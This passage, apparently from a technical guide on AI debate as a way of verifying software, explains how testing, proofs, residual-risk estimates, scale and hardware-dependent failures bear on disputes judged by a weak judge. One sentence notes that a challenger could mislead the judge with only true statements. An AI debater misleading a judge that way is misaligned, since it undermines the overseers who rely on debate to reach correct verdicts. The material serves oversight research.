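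Of the 829 programs that passed, Huang and colleagues examined 115 by hand and found that 106 were correct. The other nine had faults Java Pathfinder had not been configured to detect. Four passed the wrong variables, two did not end their threads properly, two had threads that never interacted as the task required, and one had incomplete class definitions. Even a complete search establishes only the properties the tool checks. For the queue, the test must therefore check that every item arrived exactly once.

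Huang and colleagues argue that for a simple shared counter, more threads or repetitions would produce no new kinds of behaviour. This is plausible for a counter, but a queue may fail only when full, and a test with six items would never fill a larger queue. The defender should state the bound, explain why a larger test would add nothing new, and say whether the search finished. If the tool reached its depth or time limit first, some schedules remain untested.

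### Proof

A proof can cover any number of threads and items. Suppose the repaired queue uses a single processor instruction that returns the current slot number and adds one to it, and no other thread can intervene between the two steps. If the number starts at 0, the first use returns 0, the second returns 1, and so on, whichever threads use it. No two deposits can receive the same number, so the lost update the challenger described can't happen.

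The argument is short enough for a weak judge to follow, but it does not rule out other ways to lose an item. A thread that removes items might read a slot after another thread has reserved it but before the item is there. The slot number might also grow too large and return to 0 while old items are still waiting. A proof that every item arrives exactly once would have to rule out both, and the judge would have to check that the program matches the proof's description of it. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) mentions a 2017 theft of $31 million from users of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform. The thief exploited a mistake in the implementation of a formally verified protocol.

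Whether a proof is practical also depends on the program's design. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that life-critical systems need formal mathematical validation, and that this is manageable only if engineers design the system for it from the start. A defender who writes the patch and knows a debate is coming could choose a slower design that is easier to prove correct.

### Estimating the chance of something unseen

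Often the defender can offer neither an exhaustive search nor a proof, and has only a sample of passing runs. The rule of three uses just the number of runs. Böhme's method, borrowed from ecology, also uses what happened in them. Ecologists estimate how much of a forest's wildlife they have missed from the number of species they have caught exactly once. A tester can sort runs into kinds of behaviour, such as the path each took through the code, and do the same. If f₁ kinds appeared exactly once in n runs, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows a new kind is

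f₁/n

If a kind of behaviour occurs with probability p in each independent run, it is still unseen after n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. It therefore contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ, on average, to the chance that the next run shows something new. The probability of seeing it exactly once in n runs is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is very slightly larger than that contribution. Adding up all the kinds shows that f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, slightly overestimates the chance of something new on average.

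Böhme tried this on libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading images. A fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs, ran for 12 hours and produced 63.6 million inputs without a crash. Of the paths it found, 447 appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447 / 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. A first crash would count as a new kind of behaviour, so Böhme treats the estimate as an upper limit on the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input reveals an undiscovered fault.

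The Good–Turing limit is loose for crashes alone. If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would put the crash rate below 3 / 63.6 million, about 150 times lower. Good–Turing is more useful for faults that the test can't recognise, because it estimates the chance of any new behaviour, whether or not the test would flag it. The judge can also use it to assess whether further runs are likely to turn up anything new.

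In the queue debate, the judge could sort runs by the order in which threads read and wrote the slot number when their accesses came closest together in time. If 10,000 passing runs show 12 such patterns, five of them only once, the chance that the next run shows a new pattern is about 5 in 10,000. The new pattern might be harmless, but the defender could not say that the runs had covered everything the threads can do.

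If no pattern had appeared exactly once, the estimate f₁/n would be zero, but undiscovered patterns could still remain. A pattern that occurs on average once in 20,000 runs has a 61% chance of not appearing in 10,000 runs. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, call f₁/n a conservative upper bound, but their simulation shows that this holds only on average. With 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate was at or above the true value just 53% of the time.

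Counting pieces of code instead of whole paths creates another problem, because a single run that enters a new part of the program may cover hundreds of pieces for the first time. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the hundredth run raises the number of pieces seen only once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 to estimate the chance that the next run reaches new code gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03. In tests on eight real programs, the median error of this method was a fifth of the original's. After one 24-hour session on the font library FreeType, 59 runs contained code that no other run had reached. The fuzzer then made the same number of runs again, and 58 of them reached new code, almost exactly as the method predicted.

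The meaning of any such estimate depends on where the runs came from. Runs under Fray estimate the chance that Fray will produce something new, and ordinary runs on the named machine estimate the chance for that machine. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas want to know how many users will meet an undiscovered bug, so they apply the formula to reports from people testing the software before release. The data must record every encounter with a bug, because a typical bug tracker, with one entry per bug, would make every bug look as if it had occurred once.

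The formula also assumes that the method of choosing runs stays the same, but many fuzzers, and any AI agent that learns from earlier attempts, change their search as they go. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimates of residual risk are then far too low, because the chance of finding a particular error rises during the search. A tester who relied on them might need to keep testing orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. A defender should therefore not apply the simple formula to an adaptive search.

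### How low a failure rate testing can show

Testing can't show that a failure rate is very low, however carefully the tester chooses the runs. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, because it would take far too much testing. For functions that operate continuously, the strictest level of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34 years on 1,000 machines.

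Butler and Finelli also considered models that predict reliability from how failures become rarer as developers fix bugs, and found that these models still require excessive testing. They reached the same conclusion about fault-tolerant software, which runs several separately written versions in the hope that they won't all fail together.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that scientific grounds support only relatively modest claims of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is somewhat more hopeful and shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

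Testing can easily check the failure rate alleged for the queue, but showing a rate below one in a billion would take about 95 years on one machine, even at one second per run. The defender's original claim, that the queue delivers every item exactly once, allows no failures, so no number of passing runs can establish it.

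## Failures that appear only at scale

A limit on a failure rate holds only for the conditions that were tested, including the size of the system. A program that never fails on 32 machines may fail every time on 256. A judge who has only 32 machines could collect a million clean runs and still not know whether the program fails on 256.

*Understanding and Detecting Scalability Faults in Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (2026) covers 444 of these scalability faults in ten systems. Reproducing them at full size is expensive. *Scalability Bugs* (Leesatapornwongsa, Stuardo and colleagues, 2017) quotes a developer of the data-processing system Hadoop as saying that a large test cluster costs thousands of dollars an hour to run.

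### Work that grows faster than the cluster

Cassandra is a database that spreads its data over many machines, called nodes, with no central node in charge. A customer with more than 500 nodes reported bug 6127, in which working nodes kept declaring each other dead when a large cluster started from scratch. Stuardo, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues (2019), in *ScaleCheck*, explain how this happens:

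1. Every second, each node sends its peers a "gossip" message containing its current picture of the cluster.
2. The receiving node compares that picture with its own and updates it. When a whole cluster is starting up, the update takes time proportional to N³, where N is the number of nodes, because the code runs nested loops over lists that grow with the cluster.
3. If updates take too long, unread messages pile up, and the node keeps passing on old news about its peers.
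4. Other nodes hear nothing recent about a working node and mark it as dead. They mark it as alive again when the delayed news arrives. Engineers call each of these episodes a flap.

Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues give the growth rate as MN², where M is the number of changes in a message. The two figures agree if a message reports changes to nearly every node, since M is then close to N.

Going from 32 nodes to 256 multiplies the work by 8³, or 512. An update that took 5 milliseconds on 32 nodes would take about 2.6 seconds on 256, while new messages kept arriving every second. The failure appears abruptly because a node shows no symptom while it finishes each update in time, but falls steadily further behind once it can't. Stuardo and colleagues found that the symptom appeared only with at least 256 nodes, and they counted about 2,000 flaps in a real cluster of that size.

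They also collected 55 scalability bugs that users had reported on clusters of 100 to 1,900 nodes, and traced 52 of them to loops over data that grows with the system. Forty of the 52 were in operations such as starting a cluster or removing a node. These operations run rarely, so even a very large cluster can work well for months before the bug appears.

### Rare events made common by volume

Some faults are no more likely per request in a large system, but they have far more chances to occur. If one request in a million fails, a billion requests should produce about 1,000 failures. A test of 10,000 requests has only about a 1% chance of producing any.

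In the queue example, one lost item in 2,000 runs of 10,000 items each is a rate of one in 20 million. A company that moves a billion items a day would lose about 50 a day if its threads collide as often in real use as in the test. They may collide much less often if items arrive slowly, or more often if the company runs more threads.

A judge can often test for a rare fault on one machine. At 1,000 requests per second, it takes 50 minutes to send three million requests, which give about a 95% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a million requests. For the same chance of exposing a one-in-a-billion fault, the test would take about five weeks.

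A fault that occurs only when two machines restart at the same moment, for example, cannot be reproduced on one machine. Ten machines form 45 pairs and 1,000 machines form 499,500, so the opportunities for such a fault grow much faster than the number of machines.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

A metastable failure is an overload that sustains itself after its trigger is gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021) introduced a common framework for these failures, which engineers had known under many names. The usual cause is clients repeating unanswered requests.

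*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) works through a small example in which a server can handle 10 requests per second and its clients normally send 5. A client that gets no answer within 5 seconds tries again, up to five times. For ten minutes the clients send 15 requests per second, then return to 5.

The server now has twice the capacity it needs, but whether it recovers depends on the length of its queue. If the queue holds 150 requests, a new request waits about 15 seconds, and its client has given up by then. In the simulation, the server stayed overloaded because it spent its time on requests that nobody was waiting for, while retries kept the queue full. If the queue holds 35 requests, the wait is about 3.5 seconds, so clients get answers in time and the server recovers.

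Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, identified 22 of these failures at 11 organisations. They include at least 4 of the 15 major outages in a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud-computing company. Huang and colleagues also proved that a system always recovers if its normal load is below

C / (w_L × w_C)

Here C is the normal capacity, w_L is the largest factor by which the feedback loop can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. In the example, each request can lead to six attempts, so w_L is 6. Retries don't reduce the server's capacity, so w_C is 1. The clients send 5 requests per second, which is more than the guaranteed safe load of 10/6, or about 1.7. Above the safe load, a system may or may not recover, as the two queue lengths show.

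A very small difference in conditions can determine whether a system fails. Huang and colleagues ran the database MongoDB on three servers and briefly cut the main server's processing power.

| Normal load (requests per second) | Cut in processing power | Length of cut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 6,200 | 78% | 10 seconds | Recovered |
| about 6,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Did not recover |
| about 6,200 | 80% | 9 seconds | Recovered |
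| about 4,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Recovered |

In the run that did not recover, clients were soon making about 20,000 attempts per second, and only about 600 succeeded. So a judge can watch this kind of failure on three servers. But if a difference of one second or two percentage points can change the result, the judge can't use a small test to predict whether a particular production system will fail.

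In a metastable failure, the root cause is the feedback loop, a point that Brooker (2021) calls uncontroversial. Many different triggers can start the same loop, so a challenger should direct the allegation at the loop. A defender may blame the trigger instead of the program, and the AWS outage of October 2025 shows why that might sound convincing. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), errors in the DynamoDB database ended at 2:40 a.m., but the wider disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that problems at AWS's EC2 service, which rents out virtual servers, got worse after the database had recovered.

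### Running hundreds of nodes on one machine

When Stuardo and colleagues ran 256 Cassandra nodes on one 16-core machine, they counted about 21,000 flaps, compared with 2,000 in the real cluster. The nodes competed for the processor, so each update took much longer than it would have on a separate machine. A challenger who relied on such a run would show the judge a failure that the test had largely caused.

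Their tool, ScaleCheck, corrects this by replacing the slow calculation with a pause. A preliminary run records the input, output and duration of each calculation, and the order in which messages arrive. In later runs, a node waits for the recorded duration and then uses the recorded output. Waiting takes almost no processing power, so hundreds of nodes can wait at once, and the number of flaps is close to the number in a real cluster. Stuardo and colleagues reproduced ten known bugs with ScaleCheck and found four new ones, using up to 512 nodes on a single PC.

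The pauses work only if a calculation always gives the same output for the same input and does nothing else that affects the test. ScaleCheck also deals with the number of nodes, not with heavy traffic or large amounts of data. Stuardo and colleagues say in one passage that making the recording requires a real cluster and in another that it requires a slower run on one machine, a difference that matters greatly to a judge with a small budget.

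Debaters can still dispute one part of the claim, the recorded durations, because longer pauses would produce more flaps. The judge can check the durations by running the original calculation alone on a few of the recorded inputs.

### Simulation and extrapolation

A simulator that runs the real code from a seed would miss bug 6127 unless its clock accounted for the time each calculation takes. Simpler simulations leave out the code and model only queues and delays. Cassandra's gossip method shows the danger of this simplification. The developers chose it because it was supposed to scale well, but the published design left out the time a node needs to process messages during start-up.

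Isaacs and colleagues use a series of increasingly realistic tests. A mathematical model gives answers in seconds and a simulation in minutes. An emulator, which runs on real servers but sleeps where the service would do its work, takes hours. The emulator broadly confirmed the simulation, although retries made up a 20% larger share of requests after the surge. But Isaacs and colleagues consider such results of little practical value until a test of the real system confirms them. Alvaro was more pessimistic. According to notes on the blog emptysqua.re, he said at a 2026 conference that getting the model, the simulation and the real system to agree was still too hard and took too much manual work. If the evidence comes from a simulation, the debaters still have to argue about whether the model includes everything that matters.

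Extrapolation means measuring the real program at several feasible sizes and projecting the trend. It fails if the challenger measures the symptom, because the symptom can be absent at every size tested, which makes the projection zero. Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues saw no flaps at 128 nodes for two other Cassandra bugs that caused thousands at 256.

Measuring the cause works better. Suppose an update takes 5 milliseconds on 32 nodes, 40 on 64 and 320 on 128. Each doubling of the number of nodes multiplies the time by 8, or 2³, so the time grows as the cube of the number of nodes and should pass one second at about 187 nodes.

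A small test can miss the part of the work that grows fastest. Suppose a task with N nodes takes N + N³/100,000 milliseconds. The time rises from 32.3 milliseconds at 32 nodes to 66.6 at 64, so it seems to double when the number of nodes doubles. Continuing that trend gives about 530 milliseconds at 512 nodes, but the formula gives 1,854. The defender can reasonably dispute any projection far beyond the largest measured size, and the challenger can answer by pointing to the nested loops in the code.

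### Records from production

Logs from a real deployment record how the system behaved at full scale, but unless someone independent can vouch for them, the judge must rely on the word of whoever supplied them. They also come from the version running at the time, which may not be the one under debate.

Even genuine records may leave the cause of a failure unclear. Huang and colleagues studied a load test at Twitter in which a service kept failing after operators had reduced the load to its earlier level. The measurements suggested a loop in which waiting jobs filled the memory, the program spent more time clearing memory, and jobs waited longer still. Since a correlation could not prove this, they wrote a small Java program with the same features and reproduced the loop in it. The production record shows that the failure happened at full size, and the small program shows that the proposed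 loop can produce such a failure. Together they support a fairly strong inference, but not proof, that the loop caused the failure at Twitter.

### DDBench: distributed bugs in a single container

Many bugs in distributed systems need several nodes to appear, but not hundreds. *DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) turns 60 such bugs from 13 open-source systems into repair tasks. Each task runs in one container, an isolated software environment on a single machine, where the nodes are separate processes that exchange messages.

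Each task contains the faulty code, a description of the symptom and a hidden check that runs the repaired program. An AI agent revised each check up to five times to make it reliably fail on the faulty code and pass on a correct repair. Yan and colleagues dropped any bug whose check was still unreliable, and five researchers reviewed the rest.

Ten models tried to repair the bugs, first from the symptom alone and then with short debugging notes, such as logs or comments on suspicious code.

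| What the diagnosis requires | Bugs | Average success, symptom only | Average success, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about shared state and timing across nodes | 31 | 31.0% | 50.0% |
| Following state across several processes | 15 | 48.0% | 62.7% |
| Examining one process and one triggering input | 14 | 67.9% | 77.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 fixed the most of the 31 hardest bugs when given only the symptom (51.6%), and GPT-5.4 fixed the most when given the notes (67.7%). Newer models have since overtaken both. The scores measure repair, so they don't directly show how well a model would argue about a bug or judge such an argument.

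A bug in the database Kvrocks shows how accurate logs can mislead. The notes for the bug included an accurate report that disk use had grown past 512 megabytes. Opus 4.6 noticed that a storage setting had the same value and spent 45 of its 205 steps reading the storage code. The real fault was a stuck thread that should have been copying data to another node. A challenger could mislead a judge in the same way using only true statements.

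The most encouraging result for oversight is that the checks exist, since each one is an executable counterexample for a distributed bug. Yan and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a few nodes were enough to reproduce most of the production failures examined. But they kept only bugs with stable checks, so we can't estimate from their 60 cases what share of distributed bugs could be reproduced in a container. They also explicitly exclude behaviour that emerges only at production scale.

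### What the challenger can show without the full cluster

For bug 6127, the challenger can let the judge test much of the allegation by running code. The slow calculation needs only an input that describes 256 machines, not the machines themselves. If the judge runs it on that input and it takes 2.6 seconds, the defender can no longer say that nodes keep up with their messages. But a slow calculation may not make the cluster fail. Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues point out that some fixes leave the slow calculation in place and only stop other tasks from waiting for it. The challenger therefore also needs a ScaleCheck run to connect the delay with the flaps, and a production log or an argument from the code to show that real clusters produce such inputs.

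When a fault occurs often only because the system handles many requests, the challenger can offer a failure rate measured on one machine and a count of real requests. For a self-sustaining overload, the challenger should state the load, time limits, number of retries and trigger, and predict at which nearby settings the system will recover. A small test can then confirm or refute that prediction.

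If the debate's budget allows only one full-size run, the results of smaller tests should determine its settings. Isaacs and colleagues do this for engineers at AWS. Their tools produce a single configuration that should make the service fail, and the engineers try it on the real system. The challenger should commit to a predicted result before the run, so that a pass counts as evidence against the allegation.

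Without a full-size run, the defender can still establish a narrower claim, such as that the program works on up to 128 nodes. The defender can also narrow the claim by restricting how the program is used, but that may concede much of the challenger's point. When Stuardo and colleagues reported a new flapping bug, Cassandra's developers advised users to add or remove nodes one at a time, two minutes apart, which means adding 100 nodes takes more than three hours.

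## Failures that depend on hardware or environment

Two honest debaters can run the same test on the same code and get different results because their computers differ. Suppose the patched queue loses an item in 5 of 10,000 runs on the challenger's machine and in none of 10,000 runs on the judge's. If the failure rate were 1 in 2,000 on both machines, there would be less than a 1% chance of all the judge's runs passing, so luck is a poor explanation. Some difference between the machines probably affects the result, and the judge needs to find it before deciding whether the queue is at fault.

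### How identical code comes to behave differently

Processors differ in how freely they reorder memory operations. Suppose a thread in the patched queue stores an item in a slot, then sets a flag to show that the slot is full. On x86 processors, other threads see the two writes in that order. On an ARM processor, the type in phones and many newer laptops, another thread may see the flag before the item and read an empty slot. The compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, may also swap the two writes, depending on its version and settings.

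Test failures can also depend on the operating system and supporting software. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests*, Hashemi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) ran the tests of 116 popular projects ten times on each combination of three operating systems and three versions of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. In 65 projects, some failures depended on the operating system, the Node.js version, the browser or a combination of these. One test failed on Windows because it expected forward slashes in file names. Another expected an error message whose wording had changed between versions of Node.js.

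Whether a test passes can depend on the machine's locale, its setting for language and region. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) describes 1,081 flaky tests in two web services. All the tests failed because they checked the exact text of an error message, which changes with the locale. The services checked their input the same way in every locale, so the fault was in the tests.

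### Known failures that did not come back

A judge who can't reproduce a failure may suspect that the challenger invented it. In *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects*, Leal, Silva and Teixeira measured how often genuine flaky tests fail to reproduce. They took 137 tests that Gruber and colleagues had seen both pass and fail, and reran them on a different computer. For each test they built a fresh software environment with the original version of the project's code, then ran the test 100 times on its own and another 100 times under Shaker, a tool that disturbs the test's timing by keeping the processor and memory busy.

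| Result | Tests | Share of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Both passed and failed in plain reruns | 49 | 35.8% |
| Both passed and failed under Shaker | 51 | 37.2% |
| Both passed and failed under at least one method | 62 | 45.3% |
| Passed every run under both methods | 61 | 44.5% |
| Did not complete enough runs to tell | 13 | 9.5% |
| Failed every run under both methods | 1 | 0.7% |

Stress made almost no difference overall, and chance could easily explain the two-test gap. Shaker had done far better on 75 flaky tests from Android apps, exposing 95% of them, compared with 37.5% for plain reruns.

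Running tests under load helped reproduce failures in Python tests that depend on timing. One test starts a timer, waits a second and checks that the timer is within 10 milliseconds of one second. It passed all 100 runs on an idle machine but failed 6 of 100 under load, because a busy processor sometimes resumed the program too late. Another test sends two web requests and checks that a recording program logged both. It failed 51 of 100 runs under load and none without it. But load doesn't affect tests that fail because of unlucky random numbers, which made up 19 of the 31 tests whose cause of failure was known. Network problems accounted for another six, only one of which reproduced.

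Leal and colleagues doubt that more runs would have exposed failures in many of the 61 tests that always passed. That may be too pessimistic, since 200 passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. Other tests may have needed conditions that the new set-up lacked, such as the rest of the test suite running alongside them. The sample is also small and selective, since only 137 of the original 452 tests ran under both methods.

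The results still give a rough idea of how strongly a failed reproduction counts against an alleged failure. Excluding the 13 tests with too few runs, 61 of 124 genuine flaky tests (49%) passed every time, while a test whose failure was invented would pass about 100% of the time. A clean set of runs is therefore only about twice as probable if the challenger invented the failure as if the failure is real (a likelihood ratio of about 2). A judge who initially gave the allegation a 50% chance of being true should lower that only to about 33%. Clean runs are much stronger evidence against the allegation if the challenger has stated a failure rate and the judge can use the named machine.

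### Processors that silently compute wrong results

The challenger's machine may also be defective. Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without signalling an error. The program continues with the wrong value, and the symptom can look exactly like a software bug.

In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), engineers at Facebook, now Meta, traced an application's errors to a faulty processor and warned that such problems can take months to debug. Google's *Cores that don't count* describes a correct change to a low-level library that seemed to cause errors because it made servers use some rare instructions more often, which exposed faulty processors. The queue's defender could also blame faulty processors, because the patch uses different instructions from the old lock. Meta (2022) recommended testing processors both while machines are out of service and while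 they are doing normal work.

Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that about one in 1,000 chips in Google's data centres silently corrupts data. In tests of processors known to be defective, the median rate was about one wrong output per 1,200 hours.

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored AI training at ByteDance and detected 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs across 35 million GPU hours. At that rate, a job using 10,000 GPUs would have about one incident every eight days. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible training failure.

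A defective chip may pass many tests. Lei and colleagues repeated a small training task 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run gave a different result. Another GPU passed every diagnostic test after a restart, but the fault returned a month later. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another ByteDance study, reports that some defective GPUs gave a wrong result every time the researchers replayed the work that had exposed them, while others did so as rarely as once in 100 million replays. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. Chip makers failed to reproduce a fault in 36% of the suspect chips that Google returned for analysis, although Mitra and colleagues note that some of those chips may not have been defective.

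Given these figures, the queue's defender needs evidence to blame the alleged failure on a defective processor. Only about one processor in 1,000 is defective in this way, and at one second per run, the failure occurs about every 33 minutes, roughly 2,000 times as often as errors on the median defective processor. Some defective processors fail much more often than the median, so the explanation is possible. It would be far more plausible for a failure that a company sees once a month across 100,000 machines, since about 100 of those machines could have a defective processor.

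### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

Hardware can affect results even when every chip works as designed. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each needs its own version of some of the software. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes this to three separate bugs:

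- **Misdirected requests.** Some requests went to servers configured for much longer texts. The problem initially affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. At its worst it affected 16%, a figure also reported in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).
- **A wrong setting on TPU servers.** This occasionally put unexpected characters into answers, such as Thai or Chinese characters in English text.
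- **A compiler fault on TPUs.** New code for choosing Claude's next word exposed a hidden bug in the compiler that prepares programs for these chips.

The compiler fault shows how correct source code can still produce wrong results. A language model gives each possible next token a probability. Anthropic's code calculated these probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler moved some of the steps to a more precise 32-bit format. Different steps could then give different results for which token was most probable, and the program sometimes dropped that token. A fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens also sometimes returned the wrong ones, but an earlier workaround had hidden this second problem until engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround.

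Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. The compiler fault was especially hard to study because the same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and because the fault came and went with unrelated factors, including which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

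Engineers traced the compiler fault by matching symptoms to recent changes and undoing those changes one model at a time. According to Anthropic, they first saw the fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. They later noticed that complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern, and reversed the change in that model on 12 September. They couldn't reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. They also replaced the approximate method with an exact one and worked with the compiler's developers on a repair.

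Reversing the change in Sonnet 4 was sensible because doing so had little downside and the model might have had the fault. But a challenger couldn't cite that decision as proof that Sonnet 4 had the fault.

### Swapping programs and machines

To separate a program fault from a machine fault, the judge can run both versions of the queue on several machines (a crossed design). Two machines aren't enough. If only the patched queue fails, and only on the challenger's machine, the patch may contain a fault that this type of processor exposes, or that particular processor may have a defect in an instruction that only the patch uses. The judge therefore needs a second machine of the same model, as well as one with a different processor.

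With 10,000 runs of each version on each of the three machines, the results could point to several causes.

| Where items go missing | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Patched queue on all three machines | The patch, or a miscount that its speed exposes |
| Patched queue on both machines of the same model | A fault in the patch that this model exposes, or a design flaw in the processor |
| Patched queue on the challenger's machine only | A defective processor or an unusual setting on that machine |
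| Both versions on the challenger's machine only | The same, with stronger evidence against the machine |
| Both versions on all three machines | An older fault in the queue, or a faulty test |

Google makes a similar comparison between the cores of a single machine. Mitra and colleagues suspect a core if at least 80% of the machine's operating-system crashes occur on it. They also require at least five crashes in 30 days, in at least three functions, because a hardware defect usually affects one core but many functions, while a software bug tends to crash the same function whichever core runs it. More than 70% of the cores identified this way silently corrupted data. For fewer than 10%, the engineers could find no silent corruption.

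Zheng and colleagues swap machines on a larger scale. After a suspicious failure in training, their system gives two groups of GPUs the same data and repeats the steps that led to it. If the results differ by even a single bit, at least one group is suspect, and a comparison with a third group can show which one. The system fixes the order of every calculation, because otherwise healthy machines could add numbers in different orders, round differently and produce different results. The method cut diagnosis time from days to under an hour.

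A mismatch between two runs doesn't prove the hardware is defective. Lei and colleagues traced one such mismatch to the training software, which had read invalid data and then written outside its permitted memory. Before blaming a chip, the judge should check that other machines can do the same work repeatedly without failing.

### Finding the setting that matters

Changing one setting at a time makes the result easier to interpret. In spring 2026, three problems with Anthropic's products began at different times and affected different groups of users. Together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline.

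But changing one setting at a time can miss a failure if the tester starts from a setup where the tests pass. Hashemi and colleagues found that the json-server project's tests failed on Windows with Node.js versions 18 and 20. Those versions needed the command line to turn a wildcard into a list of file names, which the Windows command line doesn't do. Version 22 can do this itself. Starting from a Linux machine with version 22, a tester who changes only the operating system or only the Node.js version will see no failure. Starting from a Windows machine with version 18, either change makes the failure disappear, so the tester learns that it depends on both the operating system and the Node.js version. Of the 65 projects with environment-dependent failures, 16 had failures that depended on a combination of the two. It is therefore better to start from a machine where the tests fail, or to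 test every combination if there are only a few.

Two machines may differ in dozens of settings, and bisection greatly shortens the search for the cause of a failure. The judge starts with the failing machine and changes half of the differing settings to match the working one. If the failure stops, the cause is among the changed settings; otherwise, it is among the rest. The judge then repeats the test on the half that contains the cause. With 16 differences and a single cause, four rounds are enough.

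When a failure is rare, each round takes many runs. If the queue fails once in 2,000 runs, a round of 5,990 runs has a 5% chance of missing the failure when it is possible. Over four rounds, the chance of at least one such miss could reach 19%. Keeping that overall chance to 5% takes about 8,700 runs per round, or nearly ten hours in total at one second per run.

A failure that needs two settings is harder to trace. If the two are in different halves, changing either half stops the failure. The judge can then search one half while leaving the other unchanged, then switch.

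### What a container fixes

Running the test in a container lets both debaters use the same compiled queue, library versions, locale and time zone. This removes many of the differences that Hashemi and colleagues found within one operating system.

A container normally uses the host machine's kernel, the central part of the operating system that manages threads and memory. It also uses the host's processor, system clock and network, and is affected by the load from other programs, so two machines running the same container can still differ. Leal and colleagues limited each container to two processors and 2 gigabytes of memory, but such limits don't reproduce another machine's timing. A virtual machine removes more of these differences because it has its own kernel, but it still usually runs on the host's processor.

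The software in a container can also change if the debaters share only the instructions for building it. The same instructions may install newer libraries a month later, and Kim and colleagues warn that even minor updates can introduce subtle differences. The debaters should therefore exchange the finished container image. If the failure still appears on only one machine, they can rule out the packaged software as the only cause and examine the hardware, kernel, load and network.

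### When one configuration counts against the program

Debaters may agree that the queue fails on a particular configuration but disagree about whether the failure counts. The specification settles this if it lists the systems the program supports. For example, Hashemi and colleagues did not count version-related failures in three projects that declared support for Node.js versions other than the ones tested.

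If the specification doesn't list the supported systems, the claim that the queue delivers every item exactly once should cover any system on which users could reasonably expect to run it. The installation instructions, the systems on which the developers test the queue, and the machines on which the company plans to use it are useful evidence of which systems those are.

The cause of the queue's failure matters more than the machine it fails on. Suppose it loses items only on ARM because its code relies on other threads seeing two ordinary writes in order. In C or C++ this is a data race, so the code is wrong on x86 too, even if nobody has seen it fail there. A new compiler version could make it fail there.

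If the debate is about whether to deploy the patch, a failure caused by a compiler mistranslating correct code counts against the patch until someone fixes or avoids the compiler bug, because users run the compiled program. The defender can still fairly say that the source code is sound. A failure caused by a defective chip counts only if the queue is supposed to tolerate faulty hardware.

A defender who adds "on x86 processors only" after seeing an ARM failure has conceded the original claim. The debaters can avoid such disputes by agreeing on a list of supported configurations before either side starts testing.

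## Narrowing a dispute to a single step of computation

Even with an agreed configuration, some runs are too long or too expensive for a judge to repeat. If two debaters report different results from such a run, the judge can find out who is wrong by rerunning a single step, using a method called refereed delegation. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) designed a version for ordinary programs and built a prototype for Windows. Their version gives the correct answer as long as at least one party is honest.

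### Searching for the first difference

Two parties who start in the same state and finish in different ones must have a first step after which their states differ, and at least one of them got that step wrong. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, describe how a judge finds it when parties A and B disagree:

1. Each party sends a hash of its final state, which covers everything in memory and in the processor's registers.
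2. The judge asks both for a hash of their state halfway through. If the two match, the first difference is in the second half. Otherwise it is in the first half.
3. The judge halves the remaining stretch in the same way until one step is left.
4. A sends the values that this step reads and writes. The judge carries out the step, and A wins if the result matches A's hash. If not, B wins.

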